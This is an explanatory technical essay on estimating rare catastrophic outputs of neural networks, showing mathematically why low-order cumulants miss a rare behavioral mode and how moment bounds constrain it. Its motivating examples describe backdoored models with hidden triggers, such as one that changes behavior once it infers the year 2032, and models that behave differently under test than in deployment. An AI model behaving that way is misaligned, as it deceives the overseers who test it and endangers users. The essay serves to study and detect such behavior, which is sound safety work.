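# Rare behavioral modes that low-order cumulants of model outputs miss

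## Rare modes, cumulants and what an estimator tracks

Developers train and test machine learning models mostly on average behavior, but a model that does well on average can still produce a few very bad outputs. Suppose an AI assistant for engineering projects gives sound advice on almost every request, but on one request in a million it suggests an action that would cause large-scale harm. If the developer can run only ten thousand tests, there is about a 99% chance that all of them go well, and the developer still cannot tell a rate of one in a million from one in a trillion. The example of the assistant comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 proposal by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The number of tests comes from *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), a critique by Matolcsi, a former researcher there.

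Instead of running the model, one could use its weights to compute a summary of its outputs over all inputs. Such a summary holds a limited set of numbers, typically the first few cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the variance. A catastrophe that happens once in a million runs may hardly change these numbers, so the summary can describe ordinary behavior accurately and still miss the catastrophe.

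### A mixture of two behaviors

Run the model on inputs drawn from some distribution D and record one number for each output, say a score for how dangerous the suggested action is. These scores form the output distribution, and for a model like the assistant it is a mixture:

output distribution = (1 − ε) × bulk + ε × rare mode

The bulk is the ordinary behavior that makes up nearly all of the distribution. The rare mode is a very unlikely component that differs sharply from the bulk. Its weight, ε, is the probability that a run falls into it, here one in a million. Its separation, Δ, is the distance between its mean and the bulk's mean, in standard deviations of the bulk. If ordinary suggestions score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful ones score around 20, then Δ is 20. The weight depends on D as well as on the model, so the same model can have a tiny ε on one set of inputs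 and a large one on another.

A trigger in the input can cause such a mode. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the Center's work, Hilton describes a model that infers the current year from the documents it receives. It behaves exactly as its developers want until the inferred year reaches 2032, then does something completely different. A tester could change the dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model could still infer the earlier year from the rest of the text.

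A rare mode can also arise on an ordinary request. A language model usually writes by sampling, which means that at each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next words and draws one. Suppose a catastrophe requires three unusual turns in the model's reasoning, each with a 1% chance given the ones before. The whole chain has probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Different chains add up, and a thousand of that size would bring ε to one in a thousand. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could do this sum for a real system. The critique's test case is to estimate how often ChatGPT, given a prompt of ten random dictionary words, would write at least a hundred words and end on a death threat, which it could reach by a great many unlikely routes.

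Triggers and sampled chains can be treated the same way mathematically because, as Hilton points out, one can regard the model as deterministic and count its random draws as extra bits of input.

### Moments and cumulants

The k-th moment of a random quantity X is the average of Xᵏ. Cumulants hold the same information in another arrangement: each one is what remains of the moment of its order after subtracting everything that the lower cumulants already account for. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, define them by writing each moment as a sum over the ways to split its factors into groups. Write κ₁ for the first cumulant, κ₂ for the second, and so on. The third moment is then

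E[X³] = κ₃ + 3κ₂κ₁ + κ₁³

where κ₃ stands for all three factors in one group, 3κ₂κ₁ for the three ways to pair two factors and leave one alone, and κ₁³ for three factors on their own.

A score that is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 1. Its second moment is 10, so its variance is 10 − 1² = 9. Its third moment is 100, so its third cumulant is 100 − 3 × 9 × 1 − 1³ = 72.

| Order | Moment | Cumulant | Cumulant of a Gaussian with the same mean and variance |
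|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the mean) | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 (the variance) | 9 |
| 3 | 100 | 72 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 414 | 0 |

Every cumulant of a Gaussian from the third on is zero, so approximating a distribution by its first two cumulants means replacing it with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. In the example, this Gaussian has mean 1 and standard deviation 3. A score of 10 is three standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian puts the probability of a score at least that high at 0.13%. The true probability is 10%, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 74, even though the mean and variance are exact.

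The third cumulant measures how much the distribution leans to one side, and later ones describe its shape in more detail. Any distribution other than a Gaussian has infinitely many nonzero cumulants (if all its cumulants exist), so a short list always leaves some out. The activations of a network's units also have joint cumulants. The joint cumulant of two activations is their covariance, and those of three or more measure what the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) loosely calls "multi-way correlation".

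The Alignment Research Center's estimators alternate between two kinds of step, which its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls deduction and projection. A deduction step performs one piece of the computation exactly. A projection step then simplifies the result, because its description would otherwise grow exponentially. The tracked statistics are those the projection keeps. In cumulant propagation, which estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, these are mainly the cumulants up to some chosen order.

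### From outputs to the probability of a catastrophe

A catastrophe detector is a function C that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The Alignment Research Center reserves "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth, and doesn't apply it to a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Its default design for C is a weaker, trusted AI system with some advantages, such as more time to think, the chance to question the stronger model about its plan, and permission to flag anything it doesn't understand.

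This design can make the estimate too low or too high. If the stronger model can produce harmful actions that the detector C has no chance of recognizing, the estimate will leave them out. A low chance of recognizing them is less damaging, because the estimate will then be too low but above zero. If C raises false alarms more often than a dangerous model produces harmful actions, the false alarms will obscure the real cases. The proposal also assumes that running C on every output after training costs too much, since otherwise a developer could often just block whatever C flags.

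Low probability estimation is the task of estimating the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, for a model M and an input x drawn from D, when that probability is too small to estimate with a feasible number of samples. Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that, with n samples, the observed fraction of catastrophes is a fair estimate as long as the true probability is larger than 1/n. When the true probability is far below 1/n, the observed fraction is almost always 0, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

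Since C outputs only 0 or 1, its mean output is the catastrophe probability, and an estimator that computed this mean exactly would solve the problem. But an estimator that works from the weights reaches this mean only after summarizing the earlier activations and scores with a few numbers, and any of these summaries can leave out a rare mode.

A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the structure of the model, without inference from sampled runs. The term has no formal definition, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates it with an example. Suppose a function takes n bits as input, a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and a check of a hundred inputs returns 1 every time. A sampling method would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because only a hundred of the 2ⁿ inputs have been checked and the analysis gives no reason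 to expect 1 from the others. This answer is obtuse for most functions in practice, but not generalizing from the checked inputs makes sense for models that might behave one way under test and another way elsewhere. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) extends this rule to every component inside the model.

Knowing a model's structure can make it possible to estimate probabilities that are too small to estimate by sampling. Suppose C outputs 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. The Alignment Research Center calculates that about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, while direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸.

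That estimate depends entirely on the assumption of independence, which Matolcsi disputes. Suppose a model turns dangerous on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears twice in ten thousand samples. Multiplying gives 8 × 10⁻¹². But if one in a hundred of the extremely untrue prompts also had the other two properties, the true figure would be two in a million, 250,000 times higher, and ten thousand samples would probably not show it. The correlation is a property of the prompts people write, so analyzing the weights can't reveal it unless training left some trace of it there. The Center's reply, as Matolcsi reports it, is that an estimate need only be as good as what the model has learned. That seems a reasonable standard for a model that deliberately misbehaves on a trigger and has learned something about how likely that trigger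 is. It helps much less with accidental misbehavior, whose frequency the model may not represent at all.

### Why one in a million matters

At ten million requests a day, a one-in-a-million risk that may look negligible for a single run would lead the assistant to suggest a catastrophic action about ten times a day. This could happen even if the assistant could not tell tests from real use. The Alignment Research Center notes that a constant probability of misbehaving can be low enough to go unnoticed during training and still high enough to make a catastrophe likely over a long deployment. OpenAI, writing about its own monitoring, also treats it as inevitable that some unforeseen failures appear only in real-world use. More testing may not catch these failures because, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), a highly intelligent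 system may not fall for testers' artificial temptations.

The inputs can also change, and ε changes with them. Wu and Hilton say they study such small probabilities for this reason, and they give jailbreaks (prompts that users craft to get around a model's safeguards) as the case where an adversary chooses the change. In the 2032 example, the mode's weight is close to zero on today's documents and jumps to nearly one on New Year's Day 2032. An estimate of 10⁻¹² on present inputs would predict harm poorly, but it would be good evidence that the dangerous mode exists.

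A crude estimate of catastrophe probability may be enough to distinguish a model that sometimes deliberately chooses catastrophic actions from a benign one. The Alignment Research Center argues that such actions are too complex for a model to take by accident, so the first model will have a far higher catastrophe probability. The difference might still be visible if an estimate were off by a factor of a thousand. But an estimator that never represented the rare mode in which the model chooses these actions would give both models the same estimate.

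### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which is about how to make a best guess at a mathematical quantity that nobody can calculate exactly. The starting estimate for E[XY] is E[X] × E[Y] when nothing is known about how X and Y are related. For example, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N, so treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. Later corrections raise this estimate by only about 30%. The same argument gives the same count for x and x + 1, which is absurd because one of two consecutive numbers is always even.

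Christiano and colleagues proposed the name "heuristic estimator" for a program that makes such default guesses and revises them when someone supplies an argument about structure it had overlooked. A rare mode in a neural network is an example of such structure, and a reasonable default guess can be badly wrong until someone points out the mode.

The Alignment Research Center's 2024 proposal applied this thinking to catastrophe probabilities. Its simplest method models the activations at each layer as a Gaussian, so it tracks two cumulants. A more elaborate method learns a set of internal features. The Center noted that a "lethality" feature might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical inputs, so a procedure that rewards average accuracy would gain little by keeping it. What to reward instead was still an open question. At that stage, the Center's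 methods had not beaten importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event common.

Since 2025 the Center has pursued the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at estimating what networks do. Wu and colleagues achieved this for wide networks with random weights, but trained networks are much harder. When Christiano took over as the Center's executive director, he put the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10% (*Returning to ARC*, 2026).

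### The claim to be tested

The claim is that low-order cumulants describe the bulk of a model's output distribution but can miss a rare mode, however severe the behavior in that mode. The Alignment Research Center accepts something close to this. Its method for random networks starts from a Gaussian and tracks the lowest-order deviations, but its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) states that specific higher-order deviations can matter much more in a trained network. Hilton reports that in small language models, a Gaussian fitted to the logits (the scores a model gives to possible next words) did not capture the tails well. The probabilities of rare outputs depend on those tails.

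Low-order cumulants can help estimate the probabilities of some rare events. On random networks, Wu and colleagues tracked cumulants up to the third order and estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could with similar compute, with a relative error under 30%. Those events lie in the far tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution, where the shape of the bulk largely determines how fast the probability falls off. But a separate mode need not follow from the shape of the bulk, since training, or an attacker who plants a backdoor, can create a branch that ordinary inputs never activate.

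A better statistic would have to be far more sensitive to such a branch than the mean and variance are, while remaining practical to compute. Candidates include higher cumulants and the probability that a particular gate opens, where a gate is a unit that is active only when its input passes a threshold. An estimator could also track the weight and mean of a suspected branch separately from everything else. But tracking a gate or a branch requires information about which one to track, and the Alignment Research Center expects that trained networks will require extra information of this kind, which it calls advice.

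## Calculating how far a rare mode moves each cumulant

The simplest model of a rare mode is a copy of the bulk that sits some distance away. Measure outputs from the bulk's mean, in standard deviations of the bulk, and take the bulk to be Gaussian. An output then comes from a Gaussian centered on 0 with probability 1 − ε, and from an equally wide Gaussian centered on Δ with probability ε. One can write the same output as a sum:

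X = Z + ΔB

Here Z is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and B is an independent variable that equals 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. When B is 0, X is an ordinary output. When B is 1, X is an output of the rare mode, which equals an ordinary output plus Δ.

This form is convenient because the cumulants of independent variables add up, a property that, as Christiano and colleagues note, essentially no other statistic has. Multiplying a variable by Δ also multiplies its k-th cumulant by Δᵏ. Therefore

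κₖ(X) = κₖ(Z) + Δᵏ κₖ(B)

The first term is the cumulant of the bulk alone, and the second is the shift that the rare mode causes.

### The shift at each order

Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so every moment of B equals ε. Subtracting what the lower cumulants account for gives

κ₁(B) = ε

κ₂(B) = ε − ε² = ε(1 − ε)

κ₃(B) = ε − 3 × ε(1 − ε) × ε − ε³ = ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)

The earlier example of a score that is 10 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest confirms the last line: 10³ × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72. For small ε, the k-th cumulant of B is about ε − (2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)ε². Replacing it with ε makes a relative error of three in a million at the third order when ε is 10⁻⁶, and 31 in a million at the sixth. So the shifts are

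- mean: εΔ
- variance: ε(1 − ε)Δ²
- k-th cumulant, for k of 3 or more: about εΔᵏ

With a weight of one in a million and a separation of 10, they come out as follows.

| Order | Bulk alone | Shift caused by the rare mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 0 | 10⁻⁶ × 10 = 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 (variance) | 1 | 10⁻⁶ × 10² = 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ × 10³ = 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻² |
| 5 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ × 10⁵ = 0.1 |
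| 6 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1 |

The standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.00005, which few estimators would pick up.

Each further order multiplies the shift by the separation Δ. If Δ is 10, the first cumulant that an estimator discards has moved ten times as far as the last one it keeps, and the shift grows by a factor of 100 over two orders. In a wide random network, by contrast, Wu and colleagues show that going up two orders divides the size of the largest cumulants by roughly the network's width, which is why a short list of cumulants works so well there.

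### The order at which the shift reaches 1

Setting εΔᵏ = 1 and taking logarithms gives k ln Δ = ln(1/ε), so the shift reaches 1 at order

k = ln(1/ε) / ln Δ

For the worked example this is 13.8 / 2.30 = 6. The engineering assistant whose harmful suggestions scored 20 has k = 13.8 / 3.00 = 4.6, so its fifth cumulant is the first to move by more than 1. A separation of 3 would require the thirteenth. The weight matters less than one might expect, because it enters only through its logarithm. With Δ = 10, a mode a thousand times rarer needs just three more orders. (For separations below about 2 the approximation κₖ(B) ≈ ε fails before the shift gets to 1, and the formula no longer applies.)

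The level of 1 is only a convention. If an estimator could measure cumulants to within 0.01, the same calculation with ln(0.01/ε) in the numerator would give order four, the highest order Wu and colleagues tracked in their experiments. A fourth cumulant of 0.01 would then be evidence of something besides the bulk, provided the bulk's own fourth cumulant were known to be zero.

In practice, language model activations are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values turn up more often than in a Gaussian, and a few of their dimensions are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirmed the heavy tails in transformers of only one to four layers. When they modeled the activations to estimate rare outputs, a Gaussian typically gave about five times the error score of Student's t-distribution, which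 has heavier tails.

A small departure of this kind is enough to hide the mode. A t-distribution with 604 degrees of freedom looks almost exactly Gaussian, and after rescaling to variance 1 its fourth cumulant is 6 / (604 − 4) = 0.01, the same as in the table. But the probability of an output above 8 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ under this distribution and near 10⁻⁶ under the mixture with the rare mode. An estimate of 0.01 for the fourth cumulant is therefore not enough to distinguish the two.

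### Modes wider or narrower than the bulk

Outputs in a rare mode may vary less or more than ordinary ones. A backdoored model might give one fixed response to its trigger, or it might behave erratically. Let s be the mode's standard deviation, still in units of the bulk's. If s is above 1, an output in the mode is an ordinary output plus an independent Gaussian Y with mean Δ and variance s² − 1, so X = Z + BY. The cumulants add as before, and for small ε the k-th cumulant of BY is close to its k-th moment, which is ε times the k-th moment of Y.

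The mean still moves by εΔ. The variance moves by ε(1 − ε)Δ² + ε(s² − 1), and the fourth cumulant by about

ε × [Δ⁴ + 6Δ²(s² − 1) + 3(s² − 1)²]

The formulas also hold for s below 1, although Y then no longer exists as a random variable. Keeping ε = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 10:

| Standard deviation of the mode | Shift of the variance | Shift of the fourth cumulant | Shift of the sixth cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
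| 0 (one fixed output) | 0.000099 | 0.0094 | 0.85 |
| 1 (same as the bulk) | 0.000100 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.000103 | 0.0118 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.000199 | 0.0988 | 74.5 |

Moderate differences in width hardly matter. A mode ten times as wide as the bulk moves the higher cumulants much more, but it only doubles the shift of the variance, from one ten-thousandth to two ten-thousandths. If such a mode were centered on the bulk, with a separation of zero, it would not move the mean or the third cumulant, but it would move the fourth by 0.03. Separation is therefore a poor measure of severity for a mode whose outputs scatter widely in both directions.

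### What the cumulants predict about the tail

Someone who wants to know how often the output exceeds 8 can calculate the true answer for the equal-width mixture directly. Ordinary outputs exceed 8 with probability 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Outputs in the rare mode are centered on 10, so they exceed 8 unless they fall more than two standard deviations below their own mean, and they do so with probability 0.977. The total is

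(1 − 10⁻⁶) × 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ + 10⁻⁶ × 0.977 ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁷

An estimator that tracks two cumulants models the output as a Gaussian with mean 0.00001 and variance 1.0001. The value 8 lies 7.9996 standard deviations above that mean, so the predicted probability of an output of at least 8 is 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. This is too low by a factor of about 1.6 billion, even though both cumulants are exact.

Adding the third and fourth cumulants helps very little. The usual way to include them is the Gram–Charlier series, which starts from the Gaussian and adds a correction for each further cumulant. The first two corrections to the probability of exceeding x are

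φ(x) × [κ₃/6 × (x² − 1) + κ₄/24 × (x³ − 3x)]

where φ(x) is the height of the Gaussian curve at x. At x = 8 the height is 5.05 × 10⁻¹⁵. The third cumulant contributes 0.001/6 × 63 = 0.0105 inside the brackets and the fourth contributes 0.01/24 × 488 = 0.203. The correction is then 5.05 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.214 = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the estimate rises to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. To reach the truth, the brackets would have to hold about 190 million.

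The failure depends on where the threshold lies.

| Threshold | True probability of exceeding it | Gaussian estimate | Estimate with third and fourth cumulants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.351 × 10⁻³ | 1.351 × 10⁻³ | 1.390 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

When the threshold is below about 4.75, most of the outputs that exceed it are unusual members of the bulk, and the Gaussian estimate is fairly accurate. Above 4.75, most of them belong to the rare mode, so the true probability stays close to one in a million until the threshold reaches the mode, while the Gaussian estimate falls toward zero. At a threshold of 3, the two extra cumulants make the estimate slightly worse. Their values are exact, but the series uses them to slightly adjust the shape of the whole curve, which puts some of the mode's effect where the mode has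 almost no outputs.

Including cumulants up to order six, where the shift reaches 1, raises the estimate at 8 only to about 2 × 10⁻¹³, still millions of times too low. Exact corrections up to order 14 bring it to 8.8 × 10⁻⁷, which happens to be close to the true value, but order 16 raises it to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and order 22 to 2 × 10⁻³. The series does converge to the right answer in this example, but it takes more than two hundred orders, and along the way the sum falls far outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. A visible shift in a cumulant can therefore indicate a rare mode without giving a usable estimate of how often it occurs.

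### Separations large enough to move the variance

A rare mode noticeably shifts even the low-order cumulants if it is far enough away. It moves the variance by about εΔ², which doubles the variance when Δ = 1/√ε. For a mode with a weight of one in a million, that is a separation of 1,000 standard deviations. Moving the mean by one standard deviation takes a separation of 1/ε, or a million standard deviations. Scores on a fixed scale from 0 to 100 could not be that far apart unless ordinary scores barely varied, but values of an unbounded quantity, such as an automated trader's daily loss, could be.

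Even then, the variance only shows that something is unusual, and only to someone who knows what the bulk's variance should have been. Under a Gaussian with variance 2, the probability of exceeding 8 is 7.7 × 10⁻⁹, about 130 times too low, and an output near 1,000 is practically impossible, although one run in a million produces one. The change in the fourth cumulant would be much harder to overlook, since it is 10⁻⁶ × 1,000⁴, or a million. If the variance is known, the formula for it also limits how far away a mode of a given weight can be.

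Between these extremes lie modes that an estimator can see in one cumulant and then mishandle by ignoring the next. Cumulant propagation sets every cumulant it doesn't track to zero. Christiano and colleagues show that this can contradict the cumulants it does track. In a slightly adjusted version of their example, X has mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0 and a fourth moment of 100, so its fourth cumulant is 97. If the sixth cumulant were zero, the sixth moment would be 15 + 15 × 97 = 1,470. The average of (100X − X³)² would then be

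10,000 × 1 − 200 × 100 + 1,470 = −8,530

which is impossible, because a square is never negative.

A rare mode can produce a fourth moment of 100 while leaving the bulk of the distribution nearly Gaussian. Christiano and colleagues give a small probability ε to the single value (97/ε)^¼ and leave the rest Gaussian. With ε = 10⁻⁶, this value is about 99, and the mode raises the variance by 1%, the fourth cumulant by 97 and the sixth by about 955,000. As ε shrinks further, a larger share of runs come from the Gaussian and the shift in the variance vanishes, but the sixth cumulant grows without limit. Zero is therefore a very poor estimate of the sixth cumulant. The first four cumulants don't determine its value, though, since a much more common mode closer to the bulk could produce the same fourth moment.

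### Absolute and relative error

Taken literally, the claim also fails when the tracked variable is the output of the catastrophe detector. The mean of that output is the catastrophe probability, and it determines all the higher cumulants. It is still hard to estimate the mean precisely enough. An estimate that may be off by 10⁻⁴ is accurate enough for most purposes, but it cannot distinguish a catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻¹² or from zero.

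The main guarantee for cumulant propagation bounds absolute error. Wu and colleagues prove that for wide random networks the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width and K the highest order tracked. For a width of 256 and K = 3, ignoring constant factors, this is 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a typical error is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. That is very accurate for outputs whose variance is around 1, but the guarantee is useless for an event with probability 10⁻⁶, because always estimating zero would give a smaller error.

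For rare events, Wu and colleagues divide the typical error by the typical size of the probability. Always answering zero has a relative error of 100%, which makes it a useful baseline. Sampling does worse than this baseline when the probability p is below 1/N, where N is the number of samples. The observed fraction has a standard deviation of about √(p/N), so its relative error is about 1/√(Np). With the 5,695 samples in their comparison and p = 10⁻⁶, the relative error is about 1,300%, because a single rare event among the samples makes the estimate 176 times too high.

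For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant propagation up to the third order had the lowest relative error, followed in order by extrapolation from the first three cumulants measured by sampling, a Gaussian fitted to sampled outputs, an estimate of zero, and plain sampling. Most of the Gaussian's error came from leaving out the third and higher cumulants. At small enough probabilities, none of the methods did much better than an estimate of zero. These networks had no planted rare mode, so even for an ordinary bulk, a short list of cumulants gives poor relative error far enough into the tail.

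The choice of error measure also affects which estimator looks best. Squared error almost ignores mistakes about tiny probabilities, so Wu and Hilton scored their estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1

| True probability | Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.006 |
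| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 992 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 10⁻¹² | infinite |

Squared error penalizes the harmless mistake in the first row most of the four and barely penalizes missing the rare event altogether. The Itakura–Saito loss reverses this. It also penalizes an estimate that is a thousand times too low far more than one that is a thousand times too high, which suits a safety test. However, it gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, but Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know those probabilities in a real deployment.

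Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero and have an adjustable exponent α. Each loss adds up the error over the probability levels t between the truth and the estimate, with a weight of about t^(−α), so errors toward zero count more as α grows. Apart from a small term that keeps the loss finite, α = 0 gives squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor m give the same loss, which is 2(√m + 1/√m − 2) after rescaling so that equal relative errors count equally at every probability.

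They also considered squaring the error in the log probability, which is symmetric too but rewards the wrong answer under uncertainty. If an auditor thinks a catastrophe probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹², the expected risk is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the auditor would get the best average score by reporting 10⁻⁹, which is 500 times lower.

On small language models, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the ranking of the two leading methods depended on α. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method, which approaches the rare event through a series of easier thresholds, was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied on the two-layer model. At α = 2, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate. The ranking at α = 2 is probably more relevant to screening a model for catastrophic behavior, since a false alarm leads only to an investigation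 and a missed mode could do far more harm. Low-order cumulants do especially badly by that standard. In the worked example, the Gaussian estimate at a threshold of 8 would have an Itakura–Saito loss of about 1.6 billion.

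## Finding the largest rare mode that known cumulants allow

Calculating a shift requires knowing the bulk and the mode, but someone auditing an estimator usually has only the tracked statistics. Suppose an auditor knows the exact values of the first K cumulants of a score and nothing else. How much probability could still lie far from the mean?

The first K cumulants determine the first K moments and vice versa, so we use moments, which are easier to work with here. We assume the score has mean 0 and measure distances in standard deviations of the whole output distribution. For a mode with a weight of one in a million, this unit is almost the same as the bulk's own standard deviation unless the mode is hundreds of standard deviations away.

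### Bounds from one, two and four moments

Markov's inequality gives a quick answer. Let K be even. Whenever the score X is at least t away from 0, Xᴷ is at least tᴷ, and Xᴷ is never negative otherwise. So the average of Xᴷ is at least tᴷ times the probability of being that far out, and therefore

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ E[Xᴷ] / tᴷ

With K = 2 this is Chebyshev's inequality, which allows a probability of 1/100 at 10 standard deviations. If the fourth moment is 3, as for a Gaussian, K = 4 gives 3/10,000.

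For scores on one side of the mean, Cantelli's inequality of 1928 improves slightly on Chebyshev's:

P(X ≥ t) ≤ 1 / (1 + t²)

The proof at t = 10 uses the function ((X + 0.1)/10.1)². This function is never negative and is at least 1 whenever X is at least 10, so its average is at least the probability that X is at least 10. When X has mean 0 and variance 1, the average is 1.01/102.01 = 1/101.

No smaller bound is possible, because one distribution attains it. That distribution has one output in 101 at exactly 10 and the rest at −0.1, which gives the required mean of 0 and variance of 1. The outputs at 10 form a rare mode with a weight of about 1%. The bulk has no spread, and all the variance comes from the gap between the two values.

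A fourth moment narrows the possibilities considerably, though not always. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, worked out the exact limit when the fourth moment is at most κ and the third is unknown. If κ is at least t² − 1 + 1/t², the two-point distribution already satisfies the condition, so the fourth moment adds nothing to Cantelli's bound. At 10 standard deviations that happens from κ = 99.01 upward, which includes the earlier example with a fourth moment of 100. For a larger t, or a smaller κ, the limit is

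(κ − 1) / ((t² − 1)² + κ − 1)

With κ = 3 and t = 10 this is 2/9,803, or about one in 4,900.

Knowing that the third moment is zero lowers the limit only slightly, to one in 5,001.5. The distribution that attains this limit is far from Gaussian. About 55% of its outputs are at 0.89, 45% are at −1.10, and the remaining one in 5,001.5 are at 10. Its first four moments are still exactly 0, 1, 0 and 3. The outputs at 10 contribute two thirds of the fourth moment, and the others contribute only one third because they are close to 1 or −1, where fourth powers are small.

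### How many orders exclude a mode of one in a million

Chebyshev posed the general problem for K moments in 1874 without a proof, and his student Markov solved it ten years later in his doctoral thesis. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999) recount this history in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* and show how to compute the best possible bound on P(X ≥ t). Any polynomial of degree K that is never negative, and is at least 1 whenever X ≥ t, has an average no smaller than P(X ≥ t). The known moments determine that average, so the best bound comes from the polynomial with the smallest average. For a single variable, finding it is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

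When the moments match a Gaussian's, there is also an explicit formula. Benjamini, Gurel-Gurevich and Peled (2012), in *On K-wise Independent Distributions and Boolean Functions*, restate the classical theorem behind it. For a value x far out in the tail, the largest possible probability of a score of at least x is, to any practical accuracy,

1 / (p₀(x)² + p₁(x)² + … + p_{K/2}(x)²)

Here the p's are the Hermite polynomials, scaled so that each has a mean square of 1 under the Gaussian. The first three are 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2. At x = 10 and K = 4 the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,900.5, which gives the figure of one in 5,001.5 above.

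| Highest order known | Gaussian moment of that order | Markov bound at 10 | Largest possible probability at 10 or above | Farthest that one in a million outputs could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/100 | 1/101 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 37.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 13.5 |
| 8 | 105 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 |
| 10 | 945 | 9.45 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.7 |

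The exact bound therefore needs eight orders to exclude a mode of weight 10⁻⁶ at 10 standard deviations. Markov's inequality narrowly fails at order eight and needs order ten. Eight orders are enough even if the mode's outputs scatter around 10 and only half of them lie above it, because that half's weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷ still exceeds the limit. Excluding a mode of weight 10⁻⁹ would take twelve orders.

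Knowing the lower moments more precisely cannot make up for missing higher ones. Even six exactly known moments allow a mode six times as heavy as the one in question. But once the eighth moment is included, fairly rough values are enough. If the first seven moments match a Gaussian's exactly, the auditor only needs to know that the eighth, which is 105 for a Gaussian, is below about 186. If the odd moments are exactly zero, all four even moments can be off by 15% at once and the bound still stays below 10⁻⁶.

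The equal-width mixture with ε = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 10 has a fourth moment of 3.01 and an eighth moment of 235, compared with 3 and 105 for a standard Gaussian. Telling 3.01 from 3 requires an error well under 1%, while an estimate within 30% would separate 235 from 105. But the auditor needs a guarantee about the eighth moment, because an estimator that stops at order four and sets the later cumulants to zero gives 105 whether or not the mode exists.

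Heavy tails can make such a guarantee impossible. A t-distribution with eight degrees of freedom has no finite eighth moment, so it has no eighth-order bound. Its sixth moment, after rescaling to variance 1, is 67.5, which gives a Markov bound of 6.75 × 10⁻⁵ at 10. With a bulk like this, an auditor could not rule out the mode by adding higher orders.

Moments are more informative about a distribution's tails than about anything else, as Lindsay and Basak (2000) argue using the same kind of bound in *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)*. At x = 0, the formula for eight Gaussian moments gives 53%, so a distribution can match all eight and still put more than half of its outputs at exactly zero.

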